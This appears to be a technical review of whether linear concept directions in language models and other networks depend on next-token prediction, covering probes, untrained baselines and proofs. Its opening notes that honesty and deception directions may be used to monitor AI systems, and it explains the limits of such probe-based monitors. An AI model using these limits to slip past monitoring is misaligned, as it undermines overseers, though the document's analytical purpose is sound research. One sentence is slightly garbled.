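# Do linear concept representations depend on next-token prediction?

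## Linear concept representations and the training objectives compared

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token (a word or fragment of a word). This list is called a hidden state, and it is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many concepts that people have words for correspond to directions in this space. For example, shifting a hidden state along one direction changes the output from male to female, and shifting it along another changes it from English to French. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks generally encode concepts in this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from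 that year.

Most of the networks in that literature are language models trained to predict the next token in a text. Anyone who hopes to read moral concepts inside AI systems has reason to ask whether the directions depend on this training. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a "truth direction" that separates true from false statements across topics, and Lee and colleagues list honesty, sycophancy and deception among the concepts that researchers have located as directions. If these directions are a by-product of predicting text, a monitor that relies on them may stop working on a system with a different training objective.

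### From a hidden state to a probability

The model stores one fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector. To predict what follows a context $x$, it takes the last hidden state $h(x)$ and computes the inner product with each unembedding vector $u_v$, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The result is the token's score. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

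$$p(v\mid x)=\frac{\exp(h(x)\cdot u_v)}{\sum_{w}\exp(h(x)\cdot u_w)}$$

In a toy model with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors, the context "The ruler of the kingdom is a" gives a last hidden state of $(1,\ 0.5)$.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Loss if it comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.25 | 1.37 |
| queen | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
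| loaf | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 2.87 |

The last column is the cross-entropy, or log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Gradient descent lowers the average loss by changing the network's parameters in many small steps.

The log-odds of two tokens are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The softmax denominator cancels in this ratio, leaving the difference between the tokens' scores. For "queen" against "king", this is $h\cdot(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}}) = (1,\ 0.5)\cdot(0,\ 2) = 1$. The log-odds of any two tokens are therefore a linear function of the last hidden state, however complicated the earlier layers are. This follows from applying softmax to inner products, so it holds even before training. But for a concept such as gender to have a direction, the vector that separates "king" from "queen" must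 also separate "man" from "woman" and "uncle" from "aunt", and the formula does not force those differences to point the same way.

### What it means for a concept to be linear

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, identified three meanings of "linear". In the first, word pairs that differ only in the concept share a direction, so $u_{\text{woman}}-u_{\text{man}}$ is a positive multiple of $u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}}$. In the second, measurement, a linear probe (a linear classifier or regression fitted to frozen hidden states) can predict the concept. In the third, intervention, usually called steering, adding a fixed vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone. In the toy model, adding $(0,\ -1)$ moves the hidden state to $(1,\ -0.5)$, which swaps the probabilities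 of "king" and "queen" and leaves "loaf" at 0.06.

Park and colleagues proved links between these meanings, which are not equivalent by definition. If the token pairs for a concept share a direction, the log-odds within every pair are linear in the last hidden state along that direction, up to a positive factor that may differ from pair to pair. The steering vector is generally a different vector, because it is in the space of hidden states and the shared direction is in the space of unembedding vectors. The two coincide under a redefined inner product that makes concepts perpendicular whenever they can vary independently, as gender and language can.

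Lee and colleagues point out that such proofs cover only the last layer, where the softmax applies, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. They also distinguish between forming a representation and using it, since a successful probe shows that a concept is linearly readable but cannot by itself show that the network's later computation uses it. They conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, layer, concept and set of inputs. The choice of concept alone can decide the outcome. In a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy when they sorted pieces into black and white, and 99% when they sorted them into "mine" and "yours".

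Training also leaves some freedom in the representations. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every last hidden state by the inverse transpose of $A$ leaves all the scores, and so the loss, unchanged. Parallel differences remain parallel under this change, and a linear probe still works with new coefficients, but lengths and angles can change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) accordingly treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. Those about shared directions and linear readability are among the more robust, while claims that unrelated concepts are orthogonal also require a choice of inner product.

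Some definitions allow a concept to occupy more than a single direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, also allows a "low-dimensional" subspace, a flat slice of the space with few dimensions. A single direction carries one number, which is enough for a contrast such as male and female but not for the days of the week. Studies collected by Lee and colleagues found that the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days on a circle, which takes two dimensions. A linear map can still recover both coordinates, though no single direction puts the days in their cyclic order. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) also allow abstract concepts in general to have more than one dimension. The concept must still fit into a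 few dimensions out of thousands, or there would be little hope of isolating it or of editing it without disturbing everything else.

### Five training objectives

Next-token prediction adds up the log loss over every position in a sequence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}=-\sum_{t}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

In next-token prediction, the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data. The sequence doesn't have to be human language. The Othello network, for example, predicts moves in a game.

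Masked prediction hides some tokens, the set $M$, and asks for them given the visible ones on both sides:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=-\sum_{j\in M}\log p(x_j\mid x_{\text{visible}})$$

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) analyses both objectives in one framework, because they share the softmax and the log loss and differ only in what counts as context. In both, the hidden state acts as a short set of coordinates for a whole probability distribution over the vocabulary.

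Latent prediction drops the vocabulary. The network receives two views of the same thing, such as two crops of one photograph or two frames of a video, and learns to predict its own hidden state for one view from its hidden state for the other. Two inputs that training treats in this way form a positive pair. The main family of such methods is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The obvious danger is collapse: a network that maps every input to the same point predicts perfectly and encodes nothing. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, review the usual guards, among them pushing unrelated inputs apart, forcing the entries of the hidden state to be uncorrelated, and taking the prediction targets from a separate teacher network. Their own method requires the hidden states to follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve of equal width in every direction. It checks this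 by projecting them onto many random lines and testing the shape on each. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, write the idealised problem for an encoder $f$ and a positive pair $(x,x')$ as

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

A constant $f$ would bring the first part to zero, but it violates the constraint.

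A world model represents the state of an environment and predicts how that state changes, often given an action. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*

, train an encoder and a predictor together on recorded video frames $o_t$ and actions $a_t$, with no reward and no text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{world}}=\lVert \mathrm{pred}(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\, G(Z),\qquad z_t=\mathrm{enc}(o_t)$$

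Here $G$ is the same Gaussian test, applied to a batch $Z$ of hidden states, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Other world models predict pixels, and some also learn from rewards.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning supplies no target to predict. The network acts, a score arrives at the end, and training raises the expected score of its policy $\pi$, the rule by which it chooses actions:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\,[R(\tau)]$$

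where $\tau$ is a whole run of actions and $R$ depends only on how the run ends. This is a special case of the general problem that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets out, in which rewards may also arrive along the way. A reasoning model can look like a pure example without being one. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained its model R1-Zero on rewards for correct final answers and proper formatting, with no worked solutions to imitate, but it started from a base model that had already learned from text. The network that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined is a cleaner case of learning from reward without language. It learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 250 million steps of play, and its input was a symbolic grid.

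### Sufficiency, necessity and ingredients

Next-token prediction is not enough to make every concept linear. One exception is the days of the week, which form a circle. Lee and colleagues report another from work on factual relations. In two language models, a linear map links countries to their capitals, but researchers found no such map from companies to their chief executives. It is still an open question which concepts become linear under this objective, at which layers, and under what conditions on the data.

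A single network that represents concepts linearly but was trained on a different objective would show that next-token prediction isn't necessary. Klindt and colleagues provide such a counterexample in theory. They proved that when a world's underlying factors are independent Gaussian variables that change in a simple way between views, the best solution to the latent-prediction problem above recovers those factors up to a rotation. A guarantee of recovery up to a linear map is called linear identifiability. Real environments don't fit these assumptions as neatly, and honesty is not a coordinate like position or speed, so the theorem doesn't settle whether networks trained on other objectives represent such concepts linearly in practice.

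The ingredients are harder to pull apart, because the objectives differ in several respects at once.

| Objective | Linear scores into softmax | Log loss on a target | Human text | Target comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | yes | yes | usually | yes |
| Masked prediction | yes | yes | usually | no |
| Latent prediction (LeJEPA) | no | no | optional | optional |
| World model (LeWorldModel) | no | no | no | yes |
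| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | often, over actions | no | optional | no target |

A comparison between a language model and a robot's world model therefore changes the loss, the readout and the data together, and any of the three could cause a difference in linearity. Comparing next-token with masked prediction on the same text is more informative because it isolates the effect of predicting the next token. There is some reason to doubt that this effect is large. Jiang and colleagues attribute linear concepts to softmax, cross-entropy and gradient descent, and in their simulations the network fills in randomly masked entries of a list of binary concepts, a task that involves no order. The data may matter more. The country–capital and company–executive relations differ in how often the two names occur together in the training text, and in the work that Lee and colleagues describe,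 linear maps appeared for the frequent pairings but not for the rare ones.

Even the line between predicting tokens and predicting hidden states is less sharp than the table makes it look. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, split the next-token loss for a context $x$ and next token $y$ into two terms:

$$-\log p(y\mid x)=-\,h(x)\cdot u_y+\log\sum_{w}\exp(h(x)\cdot u_w)$$

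The first term rewards agreement between the context's vector and the token's vector, as latent prediction does for a positive pair. The second term guards against collapse. For "queen" in the toy model, the terms are −1.5 and 1.87, which sum to the loss of 0.37. If all three tokens shared one unembedding vector, the second term would cancel any gain in the first, and the loss could not fall below $\log 3$, about 1.10. On this reading, the two objectives have the same form but differ in what they pair and how they prevent collapse.

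Gradient descent is the only factor whose effect cannot be judged from the table, because all five objectives normally rely on it. Jiang and colleagues replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each parameter, and the linear pattern persisted. But Adam still uses gradients, so the result does not show what would happen without them.

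## What a linear probe can and cannot show

Most of the evidence on how training objectives shape representations comes from linear probes. When the target is a number, such as an object's position, the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts on held-out inputs. A high score shows that a linear map can extract the information from the hidden states, but an untrained network can score just as well, so a high score alone doesn't show that training put the information there.

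### Why an untrained network can pass

No linear function of two inputs $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, separates the cases where exactly one of them is 1 from the rest. Suppose a ReLU unit is added that outputs $a+b-1$ when this is positive and 0 otherwise. The answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) then equals $a+b-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, which is linear in $a$, $b$ and the unit's output. This unit is hand-picked, but a large enough layer of units with random weights also works, because each unit becomes active in a different region of the input space and the probe can use any weighted sum of their outputs.

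Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove a general version. Suppose that a quantity equals a weighted average of infinitely many random features of the input. A layer with $d$ random units holds a sample of $d$ such features, and a probe with the right weights computes the sample average. For $k$ quantities, the expected squared error is at most

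$$\frac{k\,K^2B^2}{d}$$

where $K$ bounds the size of each feature and $B$ grows as the quantities become less smooth. Doubling the width halves the bound.

*On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (2021) derives upper and lower bounds on the width such a network needs to approximate a function, and these bounds depend on how smooth the function is. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) proves that random features cannot approximate even a single ReLU neuron unless the number of features or the size of their weights grows exponentially with the input's dimension. Whether random features matter at the widths of real networks is therefore an empirical question.

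Kutluozen and colleagues used a simulation with known underlying factors to test how well a linear probe could recover them from untrained networks. They drew pairs of numbers from a square, converted each pair into the values of 256 cosine waves with fixed random frequencies, and fed these values to a two-layer ReLU network. In untrained networks, the R² for recovering the pair rose smoothly with width and came close to 1 at about 100 units per layer. From that width on, probe results no longer distinguished untrained networks from networks trained to output the pair. Language models have much wider hidden states, but text also depends on far more than two factors.

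### Three further diagnostics

A probe predicts factors from hidden states. Reverse predictivity goes the other way and asks how much of the hidden state the factors predict. The idea comes from neuroscience, where Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, compared artificial vision networks with recordings from monkeys. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons failed to predict many of the networks' internal features. Between two monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions. With factors in place of neurons, the measure is

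$$R^2_{\text{reverse}}=1-\frac{\text{hidden-state variance left over after the best linear prediction from the factors}}{\text{total hidden-state variance}}$$

If a hidden state has 100 uncorrelated entries of equal variance and two of them are the factors, a linear probe recovers both factors perfectly. The forward R², for predicting the factors from the hidden state, is then 1, but the reverse R², for predicting the hidden state from the factors, is only 0.02.

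In the simulation, all networks of width 1,024 had a forward R² of 1.0. The reverse R² was about 0.2 for untrained networks, 0.78 for networks trained without weight decay and 0.99 for networks trained with it. If a factor lies along a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary, the readout needs large weights to amplify it, and weight decay penalises large weights. Both groups of trained networks had the same data and the same loss, so a gap of this size between two language models, or between a language model and a world model, could come from regularisation alone.

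Reverse predictivity also has an upper limit. Linear predictions of the hidden states from $r$ independent factors span at most $r$ dimensions, so the reverse R² cannot exceed the share of variance in the $r$ directions along which the hidden states vary most. Dividing the reverse R² by this limit makes it easier to compare networks whose variance is distributed differently across directions.

Spectral concentration measures whether those leading directions are themselves the factors. To compute it, one rescales the top $r$ directions to the same variance and averages the fraction of each direction's variance that is a linear function of the factors. In the simulation, trained networks scored close to 1 at every width. The score for untrained networks rose from 0.16 at width 4 to 0.71 at width 1,024, so the measure is less useful for very wide networks.

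The last diagnostic is transfer, which means fitting the probe in one condition, applying it unchanged in another with the same factors, and correlating its predictions with the true values. A probe that relies on patterns that happen to hold only in the first condition should fail in the second.

Low scores on these measures rule out the claim that the factors account for most of the variation in the representation. The representation could still encode the factors faithfully along a curve, or linearly along directions with little variance. High scores are not enough to establish the claim.

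### Results on six vision transformers

Kutluozen and colleagues then applied the diagnostics to six networks trained on real images, none of them by next-token prediction. The test scenes were cartoons of four people and two animals, drawn from the same coordinates in an underwater style and a Wild West style. The factors were twelve position coordinates. The DINO networks learned by self-distillation, which is related to latent prediction and trains a network to match the output of a teacher copy of itself. DeiT learned to classify labelled images, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. Each table cell gives the result for the trained network first, then for an untrained copy.

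| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
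| DeiT base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Training clearly adds structure that the forward score understates, but the factors account for only about a third of the variance they could. The table gives little sign that the training objective affects this share. The three sizes of DINOv3 alone span the whole range of ceiling shares, from 0.26 to 0.38. Positions can be decoded better from the largest DINOv3 model than from the smallest, even though they account for less of its variance.

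A linear probe on the raw images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, recovers the positions with an R² of 0.995, and the pixels reach 0.42 of their ceiling. Both figures are higher than those of every network in the table. On a simpler benchmark of plain shapes, an untrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61, compared with 0.09 for the trained one, because the factors already account for much of the variation in such images. Recoding the factors, for example by treating an angle as a plain number instead of a point on a circle, also changed which network scored higher in two of six comparisons on simple benchmarks.

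Transfer between styles is the better evidence that training produced something general. When the researchers averaged DINOv3's hidden states over all image patches, the correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, while the untrained copy's fell from 0.51 to 0.23. CLIP, however, did only slightly better than its untrained copy.

### Untrained baselines and random labels

The same problem arises in language models. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight language models engineering sketches written as text and compared each model with an untrained copy. They scored probes by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each class and runs from 0 to 1. For a global property, whether a sketch has too few, enough or too many constraints, the trained models reached 0.72–0.74 and the untrained ones 0.68–0.69. For local relations, such as whether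 two lines are parallel, the trained models reached 0.68–0.72 and the untrained ones 0.48–0.55. Training therefore accounts for little of the global score, although the trained scores alone would make the models seem to represent the global property slightly better than the local relations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test in which a finding counts only if the trained network's score stands out from those of many randomised networks. Twenty randomised networks are enough for the conventional 5% significance level. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. In the AI counterpart, a simple probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the hidden states of BERT, a language model, with randomly initialised weights.

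An untrained network still receives the input, and text input alone can give a probe much of the information it needs. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a probe detected the concept "ambition" with 87% accuracy from an average of Llama-3-8B's embedding vectors, which represent each token without regard to its context. Training produced those vectors, but the probe needed none of the computation in the model's later layers. A probe for honesty could likewise succeed by detecting which words are used.

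A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself during training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training a second probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, this probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. On parts of speech in the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real labels but made the probe much better at memorising.

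A linear probe was barely more accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on an untrained network (96.3%), but its selectivity was much higher, at 31.4 points against 20.6. Individual words were easier to identify from the untrained network, and the probe could use that.

Control tasks have drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that they do not resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in a control task. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy drops substantially on a random model, so the score depends on the representation as well as the probe.

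Newer designs tailor the random labels to the shortcut the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have predicted success from a hidden state's position in the text alone, so the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat the control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

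### Failed probes and unused information

A low probe score is ambiguous too. Lee and colleagues describe work in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes across several languages, so the linear probes had missed some of that structure. Networks can also represent more concepts in a hidden state than it has dimensions, and Kutluozen and colleagues note that a linear probe may then fail even though the encoding is linear. Running a nonlinear probe as well helps distinguish these cases from ones where the concept is absent. In one comparison in *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored 0.56 and a nonlinear one 0.53, which suggests that there was little information to recover.

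A probe's success reveals little about how a model behaves. When Liang and colleagues asked their eight models to name the local relations directly, the models' answers had a macro-F1 of 0.03–0.34, compared with 0.68–0.73 for probes on the same examples. Steering three of the models towards the answer "parallel" switched at most 7% of their answers to "parallel", no better than steering in random directions. Fine-tuning these three models on 400 examples raised the macro-F1 of their answers to 0.64–0.70, but it may have changed the representations as well as how the models used them.

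### Making the claim testable

Lee and colleagues argue that much of the literature does not state a falsifiable claim. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that all features are directions, and the circular representation of the days of the week refutes it. The weak form holds that some features are directions, and no counterexample can refute it because a defender can always reply that the feature in question is not one of them. New models also keep appearing, and a result for one does not carry over to the next.

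They propose to ask instead, for a given model, layer $l$, feature $y$ and distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, whether a linear map exists whose average error stays within a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\ell(W h_l(x)+b,\; y(x))\,\big]\le\varepsilon$$

The choice of dataset can reverse the conclusion, as the choice of feature did for the Othello network. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. The definition of a linear representation makes a claim about one network testable. But even an untrained network can satisfy it if the network is wide enough, so a claim about the effect of training also needs a baseline.

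A fair comparison of training objectives should therefore report:

- the model, layer, concept, dataset and tolerance, with the same concept and dataset for every objective and hidden states of similar width;
- the scores of several untrained copies of each architecture, and of the same probe on the raw input;
- the scores on random labels, with the probe's own penalty on large weights tuned separately for each network (a fixed penalty cut the untrained DINOv3 base from 0.66 to 0.33 and hardly affected the trained one);
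- a nonlinear probe next to the linear one;
- reverse predictivity with its ceiling, spectral concentration, and transfer to a new condition;
- an intervention on the hidden states, if the claim is that the network uses the concept.

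## Proofs that next-token prediction yields linear concepts

A proof that language models represent gender linearly has to show why "king" minus "queen" is parallel to "man" minus "woman", since the softmax formula alone does not ensure it. Some published proofs rely on an assumption about the statistics of text, and others on the path gradient descent takes during training.

### Equal odds make concept differences parallel

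Jiang and colleagues describe text with a list of binary concepts, such as royal or common and male or female. Every next token stands for one complete setting of the list, and no two settings share a token, so anyone who sees the token can read off all its concepts. A context settles some concepts and leaves the rest open. "The ruler of the kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal and leaves its gender open. The context affects the next token only through the concepts it settles:

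$$p(y\mid x)=p(\text{concepts of }y\mid\text{concepts settled by }x)$$

Their first theorem concerns a single concept, here gender, and all the contexts that leave it open. Suppose the model has learned the same odds of male to female in every such context, say 3 to 1, for every pair of tokens that differ only in gender. Log-odds are differences of scores, so each of these hidden states $h$ satisfies

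$$h\cdot(u_{\text{king}}-u_{\text{queen}})=\log 3\approx 1.10,\qquad h\cdot(u_{\text{man}}-u_{\text{woman}})=\log 3\approx 1.10$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$h\cdot\big[(u_{\text{king}}-u_{\text{queen}})-(u_{\text{man}}-u_{\text{woman}})\big]=0$$

The vector in square brackets is perpendicular to every hidden state that leaves gender open, and therefore to their span, the subspace of all their weighted sums. The two differences therefore have the same projection onto that span.

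The theorem gives no guarantee outside the span. Let two contexts that leave gender open have hidden states $(1,\ 0.5,\ 0)$ and $(-1,\ 0.5,\ 0)$. Let "king" minus "queen" be $(0,\ 2.2,\ 0.7)$ and "man" minus "woman" be $(0,\ 2.2,\ -1.5)$. The inner product of either hidden state with either difference is $0.5\times 2.2=1.10$. The differences match in the first two coordinates but not in the third, where both hidden states are zero. The cosine between the full difference vectors is only 0.62, where 1 would mean parallel.

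The equal-odds condition holds when the concepts are statistically independent. Gender in English is not independent of other concepts, since the odds after "The nurse said that" differ from those after "The general said that". For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result. If a concept depends directly on $k$ others, its differences lie in a subspace of at most $2^k$ dimensions, again after projection. The limit is two dimensions when $k = 1$ but 4,096 when $k = 12$, which is as many as the whole hidden state has in many language models, so the bound barely constrains a concept that depends directly on many others.

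The condition is also stricter than it looks because it covers token pairs that the context rules out. After "The ruler of the kingdom is a", the model would have to give "man" and "woman" the same 3 to 1 probability ratio, even though neither word ever follows in the idealised data, so the training text doesn't determine their ratio. Real tokens also seldom specify all their concepts. "Monarch" doesn't indicate gender, and many tokens are fragments of words.

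### Gradient descent aligns the differences without equal odds

Some contexts settle gender. In the idealised data a female token then never follows a male context, the true odds are infinite, and no finite hidden state can match them. Jiang and colleagues' second argument starts from these cases. It takes one context that settles only that the next word is male, with hidden state $h_m$, and one that settles only that it is female, with hidden state $h_f$. For a token pair with difference $\Delta$ (male minus female), they study the loss

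$$\exp(-\Delta\cdot h_m)+\exp(\Delta\cdot h_f)$$

which is small when $\Delta$ scores the male token far above the female one in the male context and far below it in the female context. The exponential stands in for the log loss, which has nearly the same shape once the model is confidently right.

Let $h_m=(1,\ 0.5)$, $h_f=(-1,\ 0.5)$ and $\Delta=(a,\ b)$. The loss becomes $2e^{-a}\cosh(b/2)$, which keeps falling as $a$ grows and, for any given $a$, is lowest at $b=0$. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing $a$ and moves $b$ toward 0. Suppose "king" minus "queen" starts at $(0,\ 1)$ and "man" minus "woman" starts at $(0,\ -2)$, which point in opposite directions. After training in small steps until each first entry reaches 8, the differences are about $(8,\ 0.14)$ and $(8,\ -0.32)$, which are almost parallel.

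The general theorem uses the known result that gradient descent on an exponential loss makes the weights grow without bound while their direction converges to the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin. All gender pairs are trained on the same two hidden states, so they share this direction, and the cosine between any two pairs' differences tends to 1. A further theorem covers the case where the hidden states are trained too. The difference $h_m-h_f$ then turns towards the same direction, so the vector for steering the concept and the vector for reading it coincide. This theorem assumes that all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, which is roughly true of random vectors in many dimensions.

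These theorems isolate a small part of the training problem. In a real softmax, each token's probability depends on all the other tokens, a real model is trained on far more than two contexts, and the alignment becomes perfect only in the limit of endless training. The simulations partly address the first two limitations. Jiang and colleagues trained models on three to seven concepts with randomly chosen dependencies, so equal odds did not hold in general. The average cosine between the unembedding differences for a concept was still between 0.97 and 1.00. Linearity also survived when they left out some contexts and some concept settings. But their model gives each context its own freely adjustable vector, as in a lookup table, instead of computing that vector with earlier layers.

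The evidence from LLaMA-2 is weaker. The average difference between the last hidden states for French and Spanish versions of the same passages aligned better with French–Spanish token pairs than with pairs for unrelated concepts, as the theory predicts. But the cosine similarities were well below those in the simulations.

In actual text the two arguments apply together, because a short context recurs with several different next tokens and is never followed by most of the vocabulary. "She is excellent at her role as a" may precede "doctor" or "lawyer" but is unlikely to precede "run". Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analysed the full log loss on such data with the hidden states held fixed. If the model has enough dimensions to fit the data, gradient descent changes the unembedding vectors differently in two perpendicular subspaces.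 In one, the score differences between tokens that follow a context converge to their log-odds. In the other, the vectors grow without limit in the direction that best separates the tokens that follow a context from those that never do.

In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) also let the hidden states vary. The growing part then comes to dominate, and it depends only on which tokens can follow a context, not on how often they do. The hidden states of contexts that allow the same next tokens end up pointing in the same direction. A concept that changes only the frequencies of the possible next tokens would keep its log-odds but account for a shrinking share of the hidden state. Their predictions matched a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. The analysis assumes that hidden states have at least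 as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, which is far from true of large language models.

Researchers also disagree about whether training text supplies odds for the model to match. Thrampoulidis considers it practically impossible that every context would have just one continuation. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), however, observes that almost all the long contexts in modern training are unique, so each has exactly one observed next token. For such data, the established theory of "neural collapse" predicts that the final hidden states encode which token comes next and nothing else that the contexts have in common. In experiments on artificial languages, transformers reached that state, but only after a period in which their hidden states were organised by the shared underlying factors. If language models finish training before the collapse, that timing partly explains why their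 concepts are readable.

### Hidden states as log posteriors

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the requirement that each token reveal all its concepts. Their concepts can have more than two values and can depend on one another in any way. One setting $c$ of all the concepts generates both the context $x$ and the next token $y$, which have no other connection:

$$p(x,y)=\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)\,p(c)$$

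Bayes' rule then gives, for any setting $c$ compatible with both,

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(c\mid x)+\log p(y\mid c)-\log p(c\mid x,y)$$

The left side does not contain $c$, so averaging the right side over settings changes nothing. Liu and colleagues weight each setting by $p(c\mid y)$, its probability given the token alone. They then subtract the same expression for a reference token $y_0$. On the left, this leaves a log-odds, which the softmax makes linear in the hidden state:

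$$h(x)\cdot(u_y-u_{y_0})=\sum_c\big[p(c\mid y)-p(c\mid y_0)\big]\log p(c\mid x)+\text{constant}-\text{remainder}$$

The constant depends on the tokens and not on the context, and the remainder collects the terms in $\log p(c\mid x,y)$. Each further token adds an equation. Once there are as many independent token differences as the hidden state has dimensions, one can solve for the hidden state:

$$h(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(c_i\mid x)\big]_i+b$$

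Here $c_i$ ranges over all settings of the concepts, and $A$ and $b$ are the same for every context. The hidden state is therefore a linear function of the log posteriors, where a posterior is the probability of a concept given the evidence. If two contexts differ in one binary concept, their hidden states differ along a fixed direction. A linear probe can read the concept if it remains separable from the others after $A$ is applied.

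That last condition is not automatically met, because twenty binary concepts have 1,048,576 settings, and a hidden state with a few thousand entries cannot preserve that many log posteriors separately. The theorem describes how the posteriors enter the hidden state, but a particular one can be recovered only if the tokens distinguish it well enough.

The approximation also requires a small remainder, which means that the context and the next token together must leave little doubt about the concepts. For example, a context might leave gender uncertain, with odds of 3 to 1. If the next token is "king", the pair settles gender and the remainder is zero. If it is "monarch", the token adds no information about gender, so the remainder equals the gender term and cancels it. The proof therefore allows tokens that leave some concepts unspecified, as long as the context specifies them.

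When some doubt remains, two more conditions keep the remainder small. One limits how much the probabilities of the settings, given both context and token, may differ between the chosen tokens. The other requires $p(c\mid y)$ to change little from token to token. This second condition is in tension with the theorem, because $A$ is built from those changes, and for "king" and "queen" they are as large as possible. The shared-concept model is also an idealisation. In English, "Los" makes "Angeles" likely simply because of wording, and the model can account for this only by treating such facts as concepts.

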